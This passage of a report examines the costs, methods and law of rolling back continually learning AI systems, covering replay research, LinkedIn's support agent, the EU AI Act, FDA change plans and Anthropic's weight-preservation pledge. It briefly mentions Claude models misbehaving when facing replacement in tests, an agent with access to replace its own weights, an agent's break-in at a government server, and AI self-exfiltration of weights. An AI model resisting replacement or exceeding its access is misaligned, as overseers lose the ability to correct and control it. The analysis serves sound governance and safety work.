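| Recovery by the small model | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o in the same program | 32.5% | 45.0% |

Recovery restored most of what the agent could do without interference. The same agent scored 35.3% in one undisturbed test and 42.5% in the other, so differences of a few points could be chance. The scores also leave out tasks that the program wrongly handed to a person. With GPT-4o mini, a weaker main agent, the score after recovery was only 7.5%, compared with 20% without interference. The researchers say the weaker agent often failed to use the warning it was given.

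All of these tests involved agents that had only read things. For writes, the researchers tested the program's separate steps on sample prompts, and another language model graded the answers. The score for judging whether a write can be reversed improved least with training, from 0.72 to 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the researchers admit that their grader might not notice if the program invented a way to undo something. Such an error would be harmless in the current version, which refers every write to a person, but it would matter in the next planned version, which is to carry out the reversals itself.

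## The cost of reverting a system that has learned on the job

An agent reverted to an earlier version loses whatever it has learned since then. For most of today's assistants that loss is small, because their weights are frozen and their memory holds short notes. It would be much larger if AI systems learned a job the way people do, over months of practice.

### Why experience is valuable

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that workers are useful mainly because of this kind of learning, in which they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing for themselves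 what interested his audience. A model also improved within a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He therefore still paid a person for work that a model could technically do.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. He expected models to become far more valuable then, partly because copies of a model can pool what they learn. Pooling also means that a company rolling back a model shared by a thousand offices loses what the model learned in all of them, whereas dismissing an editor loses only one person's experience.

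Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the problem is important, but others think Patel overstates it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied below the essay that something other than learning on the job limits AI at most useful tasks, and that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast chores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, expects models to transform the world even if they never learn continually. Patel wrote in a follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the labs build skills such as making PowerPoint slides into their models before release. A rollback to the released checkpoint keeps those skills, so less is lost if the lab taught the model more before release.

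According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million to retrain open models automatically after release, using feedback from customers' work. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts and valuing companies. Trajectory's founders compare a base model to a brilliant graduate student in a first job, and say the economy pays more for people with thirty years' experience. If the comparison is fair, rolling a model back to its base version removes the experience that made it more valuable.

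### When a rollback pays

Suppose a fault has a probability p of causing a loss L. Reverting costs a fixed amount F, for reinstalling and retesting the old version, plus c for each of the n weeks of learning that the company has to repeat. Reverting pays when

pL > F + cn

In this invented example, F is 20,000 dollars, c is 10,000 dollars, and the fault has a 10% chance of causing a loss of a million dollars, so the expected harm is 100,000 dollars. The table shows how the answer changes as the system learns.

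| Weeks since the last good version | Cost of reverting | Chance of a million-dollar loss needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60,000 dollars | 6% |
| 8 | 100,000 dollars | 10% |
| 52 | 540,000 dollars | 54% |
| 52, with 90% of the learning replayed | 72,000 dollars | 7.2% |

The company should revert in week 4 but not in week 52, although the fault is just as dangerous. After a year, it would rationally keep running a system it believes has a one in ten chance of costing it a million dollars. It would also tolerate much worse faults than it would have at the start.

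The cost of reverting depends on the time since the last good version, which can be much shorter than the system's time in service. If the company has a tested copy from four weeks ago that predates the fault, reverting costs 60,000 dollars even if the system has been learning for a year. The copy is then worth 480,000 dollars to the company.

Replay, in which the company teaches the restored version most of what it has lost, changes the answer too. If 90% of the learning can safely return this way, the cost after a year is

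20,000 + 0.1 × 520,000 = 72,000 dollars

and reverting pays again. The company needs to recover at least 85% for this to work, and the sum treats the replay itself as free.

The formula compares reverting only with doing nothing, and leaves out repairing the system without a rollback. If a targeted repair costs 30,000 dollars and removes 80% of the danger, the company gains 50,000 dollars from it, compared with 28,000 from the rollback with replay.

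### What the sum leaves out

The loss L counts only the company's own losses. If customers would lose another five million dollars that the company never has to repay, the full expected harm is 600,000 dollars, and reverting is worthwhile after a year even without replay. Reverting would still cost the company more than it could expect to save. Some harm can't be repaired with any amount of money. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a software rollback can't reverse an injury or recover a missed window for medical treatment, and can't by itself correct denied entitlements. If a system makes such decisions, more people may be harmed each week the company spends deciding whether to roll it back.

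The company also rarely knows that p is 10%. Often it only suspects a fault, with perhaps one chance in ten that the fault is real and will certainly cause the loss. If 15,000 dollars of testing would settle the question, the company pays that amount and, one time in ten, another 540,000 for the rollback. The average cost is 69,000 dollars, which is less than the 100,000 it expects to lose by ignoring the suspicion and much less than the cost of reverting at once. Testing first works only if the loss doesn't occur during the tests, so the company may have to suspend the riskiest functions in the meantime.

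F grows as the company and its customers come to depend on the system. In week 4, the staff who used to do the work are still there. By week 52, the company may have moved them to other jobs and promised customers faster service, and some customers may object to losing a version they like, as some GPT-4o users did in 2025.

### Measured costs of switching and retraining

Few companies publish what a rollback cost them, but there is evidence on a related task, replacing a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for the changes developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. The median change added 6 lines of code if the application only sent prompts to a model, 63 if it was an agent, 155 if it searched stored documents and 693 if it used a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can't be moved to a new base model. The fine-tuned group had only 62 applications.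 In a smaller, hand-checked sample, the agent, document-search and fine-tuned applications needed between 224 and 411 lines.

Lines of code don't measure testing, which most of these developers seem to have skipped. Only 11% of the changes added any automated check. Kim also estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the old model had shut down, though the providers had announced the shutdown dates. An emergency rollback comes with no notice, so companies are unlikely to be better prepared for one.

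Some firms replace their models so regularly that no single model accumulates many years of learning. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen AI products that has to change models roughly every 12 months because the old ones are retired. At Tursio, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the first move to a new model took a couple of months, and a set of migration tests later cut this to a couple of weeks. A firm that migrates this often already has the tools for a rollback, but its prompts and notes survive each move, along with their faults.

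The performance lost by running an old version is easiest to see in advertising, where models predict which ads people will click. *X-split Argus* (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and measured its advantage over the existing production system as the training data aged. The advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day over the four days tested, so the company now fine-tunes the model daily on the most recent three days of clicks. A model like this probably recovers quickly from a rollback, because it can relearn most of what it needs from recent data. Other operators can estimate their loss by running the old version on this week's requests. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes a calculation of this type that weighs the loss from using a stale model against the cost of training a new one.

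The cost of reverting has an upper limit if learning goes out of date. If each week's learning is worth 10,000 dollars at first and loses a tenth of its remaining value every week, a year of it is worth about 100,000 dollars. A rollback then costs about 120,000 dollars, compared with 540,000 if the learning kept its full value.

Learning on the job can even make an agent perform worse. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory design for agents, reports that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can perform worse than one with no memory. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) guards against a similar problem by routinely clearing the agent's notes on each task after every three training attempts, because edits from an early, weaker version of the agent can mislead later ones.

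### Replaying what the system learned

Developers usually discard the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning once they have used them. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, kept them and found that they contain nearly everything the model learned. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights for 1,000 steps. They then went back to the base model and trained it to imitate the saved answers in their original order, without telling it which were right or wrong. Across four benchmarks, its scores stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on average.

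Repeating the original reward-based training on the saved answers raised accuracy on maths problems at first, but accuracy then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. Tiny numerical differences soon make the replayed model differ slightly from the one that wrote the answers. A term in the reward formula then increases that difference, whereas imitation reduces it. Imitation might therefore help Cursor, because users' reactions to a faulty Composer are off-policy for a restored checkpoint, meaning they are responses to a different model's output.

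The order of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers replayed them from last to first, the score on one maths test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model imitated its earlier, weaker answers. The latest answers were so informative that training on the final batch alone, a thousandth of the total, was often enough to recover most of the improvement. On a set of logic puzzles, this cut the base model's gap to the trained one from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model on a different test needed the last 50 batches.

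Imitation copies whatever is in the answers, which makes it hard to recover the learning without the fault. If a fault has been growing for weeks, the latest answers contain most of the skill but also the fault at its worst. A program can find and remove every answer with a broken tool call, but flattery or a slight loss of caution is much harder to filter out. The 90% in the calculation is therefore plausible for visible faults and optimistic for subtle ones.

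*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a fault returns after a repair to an agent's memory. It compares two methods on 150 test cases in which the faulty memory was already known. The selective method traces what depended on the bad memory and recomputes only the parts that the answer needs. The broader method lets a language model judge what to repair, and recomputes more. The selective method corrected the immediate answer more often, in 85.3% of cases against 77.3%, and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the fault came back in 26.6% of cases, against 12.1% for the broader method.

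A 26.6% chance of recurrence lowers the expected harm avoided from 100,000 dollars to 73,400, which barely covers the 72,000-dollar cost of the rollback. At 12.1%, the rollback avoids 87,900 dollars of harm and leaves a comfortable margin, so the cheaper replay could be the worse value.

A company can also use saved answers to train a successor. Sheng and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on the larger model's archive, and it did about as well on two maths tests as a copy trained on fresh answers from the finished model. So withdrawing a model doesn't have to destroy what it learned, though a successor may inherit the fault from the same saved answers. Replay also requires an archive, which a firm like Bosch may not have.

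Replay occasionally leaves a system better than it was. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinner in a robot-folding contest reports that he rolled his model back by a few days on four occasions, each time training it on all the data collected since, including data from the newer versions. He says this reliably freed the model from habits it had settled into during continuous training, though he ran no controlled comparison.

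### LinkedIn's support agent

LinkedIn, the professional network, has a customer support agent that improves about once a week while its weights stay the same. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, explain that they avoided fine-tuning because support information changes too fast for it. The agent runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt changes, along with the settings for searching LinkedIn's help articles. A cycle takes hours to days:

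1. A program scores a set of candidate prompts on test conversations and keeps the best.
2. It blends pairs of these and alters the results to make new candidates, then repeats the scoring for several generations.
3. It rejects any prompt that breaks a business rule, however well the prompt scores.
4. The winning prompt has to pass regression tests, and LinkedIn then introduces it in stages.
5. If a safeguard fails, the system returns to the previous version.

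LinkedIn's agent remembers nothing from one session to the next. Anything it needs to know for longer has to go into a version that LinkedIn has tested and saved, so one angry customer can't change how the agent treats the next. Refreshing the help articles doesn't delete the old ones, because the system only moves a pointer to the newest set. When a search index became polluted and needed hours of rebuilding, engineers redirected queries to articles they knew were safe, and service recovered in minutes.

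Reverting this agent by a week is a minor setback. Going back much further should also be manageable, since LinkedIn can rerun the search from an old prompt on stored conversations, without another year of live customers. But LinkedIn saves whole prompts and search settings, and the engineers don't describe removing a single lesson. Blending makes that harder, because a bad instruction from week 10 may be in every prompt since.

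*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a finer-grained arrangement, in which a library can store each lesson with its own sources, dependencies, test results and an earlier version to return to. At the end of the year, restoring the invented company's system to its version from before week 10 would cost $450,000, while removing only that week's lesson would cost $30,000 if nothing else depended on it. Such tools are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

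LinkedIn tested the agent for two weeks on live traffic, with half the users on the original agent, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search method.

| Outcome | Original agent | Self-evolving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Conversations sent to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

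The last row is based on 356 decisions for each agent, and the others on tens of thousands of conversations. The new agent differed from the old one in several ways, so the test can't separate the value of weekly learning from that of a better search method. Two weeks is also too short to show learning accumulate. The separate evidence for the prompt search is weak. On 30 test examples, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% in two generations, which is two more correct answers.

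The cost of going back to the original agent can be estimated from the test. The two groups had about 88,700 conversations about product questions. At the original agent's success rate, roughly 8,000 more of them would have needed a person to resolve them than at the new agent's rate. If each of those costs five dollars of staff time, which is a guess, a full return to the original agent would cost about 20,000 dollars a week until LinkedIn repaired the new one.

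## Laws and proposals on keeping checkpoints and agent state

LinkedIn keeps earlier versions of its support agent because they are useful, and the law would seldom require it to. AI-specific rules in Europe and America mainly require companies to keep documents and logs. None of the AI-specific rules described below expressly requires keeping model weights or agent state, though some are hard to follow without doing so.

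### Documents and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

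Under the EU AI Act, the company responsible for a high-risk system (the provider) has to assess whether the system conforms to the Act before it goes on sale. If a later change may affect compliance or alters the system's purpose, the system legally counts as new and needs another assessment. A system that learns every day could not practically be reassessed after every change, so *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from continued learning, provided that the company planned and assessed them at the start. The provider also has to describe the planned changes to its customers, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

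Providers therefore have a reason to anticipate a wide range of changes in their first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that regularly retrains its hiring tool on the past twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. In another case, the tool's vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether either change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

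Providers of learning systems must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. If the retailer mostly hires people the tool ranked highly, and the tool then learns from those hires, the hiring data will appear to confirm its rankings.

The Act's record-keeping rules cover less than a rollback would need.

| Item | Minimum period | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
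| Technical documentation, quality-management documents, records of changes that outside assessors approved | 10 years after the system goes on sale | Provider |
| Automatic logs of the system's operation | Six months, or longer if the purpose calls for it | Provider and customer, each for the logs it controls |
| Weights, adapters, memory | None stated | Nobody |

Suppose a hiring tool goes on sale in January 2028 and retrains every three months. It rejects an applicant in May, and she complains the following March. The provider still has documents that describe the tool, but it may have deleted the logs in November, and it had no duty to keep the weights that ranked her. Without those weights, nobody could run her application through the same version again. A regulator might decide that a hiring tool's logs should be kept for more than six months, but that wouldn't preserve the weights.

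When a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A customer who has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Restoring an earlier version is one way to correct a system, but a provider that has no earlier version can comply by withdrawing the system. Under the Act, a provider "may" also use backup plans to make a system robust. The Act requires that people can stop the system safely, which protects the public but leaves the customer without a working system.

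The Act also assesses systems one at a time, so it can miss problems that arise when one system depends on another, as in CERRE's hospital example. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan approved in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested with, and its performance may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Its performance could also get worse if its provider adjusted it to the new scores and the hospital then restored the old risk model.

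Most of the systems described so far, including ChatGPT, Composer and LinkedIn's support agent, are not high-risk in ordinary use. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment, so there is no agreed baseline for judging later changes.

### Rules for the largest models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, is the main guide for companies that make the models behind such systems. Companies that sign it agree to keep their model documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years. For models that could pose the most serious risks, they also agree to protect the weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, so the code allows for deletion.

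California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new or substantially modified model before releasing it. If they redact these documents, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended text follows California's closely. Both laws cover disclosure, and neither requires developers to be able to restore an earlier model.

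### A change control plan for a patient monitor

American rules for medical devices come closest to requiring a saved copy of the original version. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the agency to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. A plan can cover both updates that staff install by hand and continuous learning, in which software updates the model automatically.

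In the 2024 version, the FDA gives the example of software that analyses signals from intensive-care patients, such as blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA uses letters instead of figures, so suppose that the original detects 90% of emergencies and that the plan allows this rate to fall by at most three percentage points.

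1. The manufacturer describes the change: fewer false alarms, with detection no more than three points below the original.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and installing the update. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each planned change alone and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
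5. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on data that it kept out of training. It compares the result with the original and with the latest version.
6. If the new model passes, the manufacturer installs it, updates the labelling, informs users and records the change, without asking the FDA again. If it fails for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install it.

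Because step 5 includes the original, it would catch a slow decline like the one imagined for Composer. If each update lost one point of detection, the fourth would be four points below the original and would fail.

To make this comparison on new patients, the manufacturer needs a working copy of the original model. It could instead reuse the old test data and the original's saved results, but the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they use test data repeatedly. A manufacturer that follows the advice will therefore usually keep the first version, although the FDA doesn't tell it to keep the weights. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a later device because it resembles this one, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA authorised before any planned changes, which is another reason to keep that version.

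In a variation on the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The plan covered reducing false alarms but not prediction, so the manufacturer needs new authorisation before it can advertise the prediction feature. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the agency can seize it.

The FDA gives much less advice on returning devices to an earlier version. Near the end of a long list of questions, it asks manufacturers whether there will be criteria or a plan for doing so, "if applicable". The guidance isn't binding. A manufacturer that did return to an earlier version would also have to restore the old labelling, because a device whose label describes an update it doesn't have may count as misbranded. According to a summary of the current guidance by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the label should explain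 how users will learn of changes, for example through a version history.

FDA rules have required medical device manufacturers to keep quality records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of those rules with an international standard whose requirements it considers substantially similar.

The guidance also allows a manufacturer to update software at a single hospital. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, so that it suits patients with a particular condition, and installs the new model only where it applies. Each of those hospitals would then have its own last good version, just as each customer with an adapter does.

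### Bank backups and evidence in lawsuits

Some laws that aren't about AI come closer to requiring firms to keep agent state. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to decide which data to back up and how often, based on how critical it is, and to test periodically that they can restore it. If a bank's staff rely on notes that an agent keeps about customers, those notes are data, and the bank would find it hard to justify not backing them up. The Act wouldn't necessarily cover the weights of a model that the bank rents from a lab.

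In American federal courts, a company that expects to be sued must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for losing electronic records it should have kept. If a model's advice injured someone, the version that gave the advice and the memory it had read are plausibly evidence. The duty starts only when the company expects a lawsuit, and by then a model that updates every five hours may have changed hundreds of times.

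### Anthropic's pledge

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic went further than the law requires. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, published that November, thezvi wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

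Anthropic gave several reasons for the pledge. In invented test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company also mentioned users who value a particular model, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. *Model weight preservation*, a newsletter post on the last of these reasons, welcomes the pledge as a precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct help to models is weaker than it first seems. Anthropic did not list recovery from a faulty update as a reason, and the case for rollback doesn't depend on whether preservation helps the models themselves.

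Anthropic promised to store its models' weights, but not to keep all of the models running. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic can't yet do this for every model because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

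The pledge works well for a company that releases a few fixed models a year. It would be harder to interpret if Anthropic adopted continual learning. If every update counts as a released model, a lab on Cursor's five-hour update cycle would have to keep about 1,750 models a year. If only the named product counts, the lab could keep one copy and discard the rest. The pledge also doesn't mention the instructions, tools and customer memories that went with each model.

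### Software escrow

Anthropic's pledge lasts only as long as the company, and its customers can't enforce it by taking a copy of the model. Businesses that depend on a supplier's software have long dealt with this problem through escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent company, and the contract lets the customer collect the code and keep the program running if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. A careful customer also pays the escrow company to test the deposit by building the program from it, because a deposit with one missing component may be useless.

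Escrow could help customers whose fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working in January 2027. OpenAI would deposit the base weights once, along with each customer's adapter. After the model's retirement, the escrow company or a cloud provider would run it for customers who still needed it, since few customers own suitable chips. The deposit would also need to include the software that runs the model, and test questions with the original answers to check that the restored version behaves as before.

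OpenAI would have little reason to agree, because its weights are among its most valuable assets and storing them at a second site would increase the risk of theft. Customers might have more success asking for escrow of the adapter, training data, agent memory and test results specific to them. These would at least shorten the move to another base model.

A single deposit soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. The contract would have to require new deposits on a schedule, as software contracts often do for new releases, and the escrow company would have to test them.

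### What a retention rule would have to specify

A law that told companies to "keep previous versions" would be easy to obey and of little use, because OpenAI could comply by keeping old weights, and an agent's operator by keeping a folder of old prompts. To be useful, the rule would have to settle at least five points. The answers given here follow from the failures described in earlier sections.

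| Question | Possible answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers? | Weights, adapters, memory and scaffold from the same moment, with a list of the agent's external actions since | Restoring one layer alone creates a combination that nobody has tested |
| How often? | At each release, and continuously for memory, through a log with occasional full copies | Memory changes between releases |
| For how long? | Longer than a serious fault is likely to go unnoticed | Otherwise every remaining copy contains the fault |
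| Who holds the copies? | An account that neither the agent nor its daily operators can alter | Irregular's agent had the access to replace the weights it ran on |
| Which drill? | Restore a copy in isolation, then run the original tests and a sample of current requests | The old version may not suit new inputs |

A drill of this kind would have been valuable at Knight Capital. The old trading code would have passed any test that used old orders, because only that day's orders carried the reused flag that triggered Power Peg. Running those orders on a test server would have triggered it without losing any money.

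The retention period is the hardest to set. OpenAI took 54 days to find its agent's break-in at the Australian government server, and a subtle change in behaviour could take much longer to notice. Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every five hours, or 4.8 a day. Keeping all of them for two years would mean storing

4.8 × 730 = 3,504 copies

The company could instead keep every copy for two weeks (67 copies), then one a day up to day 90 (76), then one a month up to two years (21), for a total of 164 copies. If it discovers a fault that began 60 days ago, it would lose at most one extra day of learning because of the thinning. For a fault that began 300 days ago, it could lose an extra month. A regulator could set a schedule like this in a few lines and vary it with the harm a system can do, since it would make little sense to apply the same rules to a restaurant's booking assistant and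 a hospital's alarm system.

### Duties to delete, and the ChatGPT order

Other laws can require companies to delete data or models. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. Europe's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that a regulator could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. Keeping old checkpoints of such models for a possible rollback would violate this kind of order.

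The best-known conflict between keeping and deleting data arose in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for users, and on 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it.

Under the order, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats, including those on sensitive subjects such as illness, that users would have expected to be gone within 30 days. The order covered people on ChatGPT's free and consumer plans and many developers, although none of them was a party to the case. It didn't cover business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld it in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26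 September, after 136 days, though OpenAI still had to hold some of the data it had already kept.

The Times feared that evidence would disappear, while users had relied on a promise of deletion. The court resolved this by having OpenAI keep the chats apart from its ordinary data and restrict who could see them. A retention rule for agent memory could use the same solution, but it would face the same objection, that a stored copy can be demanded later. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats from the logs it had kept, with identifying details removed.

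OpenAI couldn't have used the preserved chats to restore an earlier state of ChatGPT either, because they recorded what ChatGPT had written but not the weights, instructions and memory that produced it. A legislature that wanted both to preserve evidence of harm and to make rollback possible would have to require logs for the first purpose and the system's state for the second.

Engineers can reduce the conflict for memory by encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the person asks for deletion, which makes those entries unreadable in every snapshot. They can also keep a list of deletion requests and apply it whenever they restore an old copy. Without that list, a rollback to March would bring back everything that users deleted in April. Neither method works for weights, because nobody can encrypt one person's influence on them separately. The operator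 has to retrain without that person's data or delete the checkpoint, so short retention periods are safer for weights that learn from personal conversations.

Stored weights can also be stolen. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model turned out to be able to help build biological weapons or improve itself, Anthropic might have to break its pledge and destroy the weights, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out. This is a strong objection to an unconditional promise but a weaker one to a rollback rule. A company that withdraws such a model needs the previous version, which should be less dangerous, and a rule could let a regulator approve destroying the rest. Earlier versions aren't always safer, though, because a checkpoint from before safety training may have most of the same abilities and not refuse harmful requests.

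Storage costs less than any of this. At a typical cloud price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, storing the 164 copies, at one terabyte each, would cost about 39,000 dollars a year. Staff time for regular restore drills would probably cost more.

### Liability for what a model learns from its users

Retention rules rely on identifying which company is responsible for a version. Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning could make this difficult. He presents the argument as speculation about a technology that general-purpose models don't yet have.

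He first discusses rules that treat a model as a finished product. The EU and California both decide which models carry special duties partly by the computing power used to train them. If a model gains abilities through use, that figure becomes a worse guide to what it can do, and audits go out of date as well. Rules on the developer's general practices have the same problem, because some of the important changes happen after the developer has finished its work. In the extreme case, each user could have a different model.

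California's law partly accounts for this, since it counts the computing power a developer uses for later training as well as for the first run. But a model that learns a dangerous skill from a few thousand conversations is unlikely to reach the law's threshold as a result. A model first trained with a tenth of the threshold would need nine times its original computing power in later training to reach it.

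The argument applies best to models that learn separately for each user with little supervision. Cursor instead tests one shared version before each release, so it keeps both what the model has learned and control over the model. A regulator could require a company like Cursor to test its model on a schedule, compare it with a fixed earlier version and keep that version, much as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might limit how developers let their models change, and says much will depend on whether companies continue to host the models centrally.

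His second point is about liability. In his example, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches the model, through use, to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but had no means of understanding it. The developer understands such models best but had taken effective precautions. The software company falls somewhere in between. Labs are a convenient target for regulation today because they have both the expertise and the control, but continual learning would give some of the control to users who lack the expertise.

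The column in Mint, by a lawyer who doesn't mention Wilf-Townsend, would hold the agent's side liable. It compares AI to electricity, where the power company's responsibility ends at the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Whoever deploys a learning model would then be strictly liable for any harm, even if they took every precaution. The aim is to make people careful about using such models.

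The comparison is weaker than it looks, because household wiring doesn't change according to a method that the power company designed. An insurance agent would also struggle to check the tool for racial bias. Suppose it recommends cover for 60% of the agent's 350 white clients and 50% of the 50 black clients. With so few cases, a gap that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five, even if the tool treated everyone alike. The software company could send every customer's version the same invented applications, differing only in the client's race, and find the fault in an afternoon.

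European law already takes a position between the two. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if it came from software or updates under their control. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then resells it is liable in the manufacturer's place. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the insurance clients, who would have to rely on discrimination law.

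Under the AI Act, someone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over documentation and give reasonable technical access. It is unclear whether an insurance agent "makes" a modification just by using a tool that learns. CERRE also finds the rules unsuited to AI agents that drift into high-risk work by themselves, because the rules assume that somebody decided to change the system's purpose.

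Whoever pays, someone has to be able to restore the tool to its state before it began to discriminate. The insurance agent can't do that unless the software company saved dated versions of that agent's copy and will restore one on request. Strict liability for the agent would be easier to defend if the law also gave the agent a right to those versions, since an agent who noticed a problem could then have an earlier version restored instead of giving up the tool.
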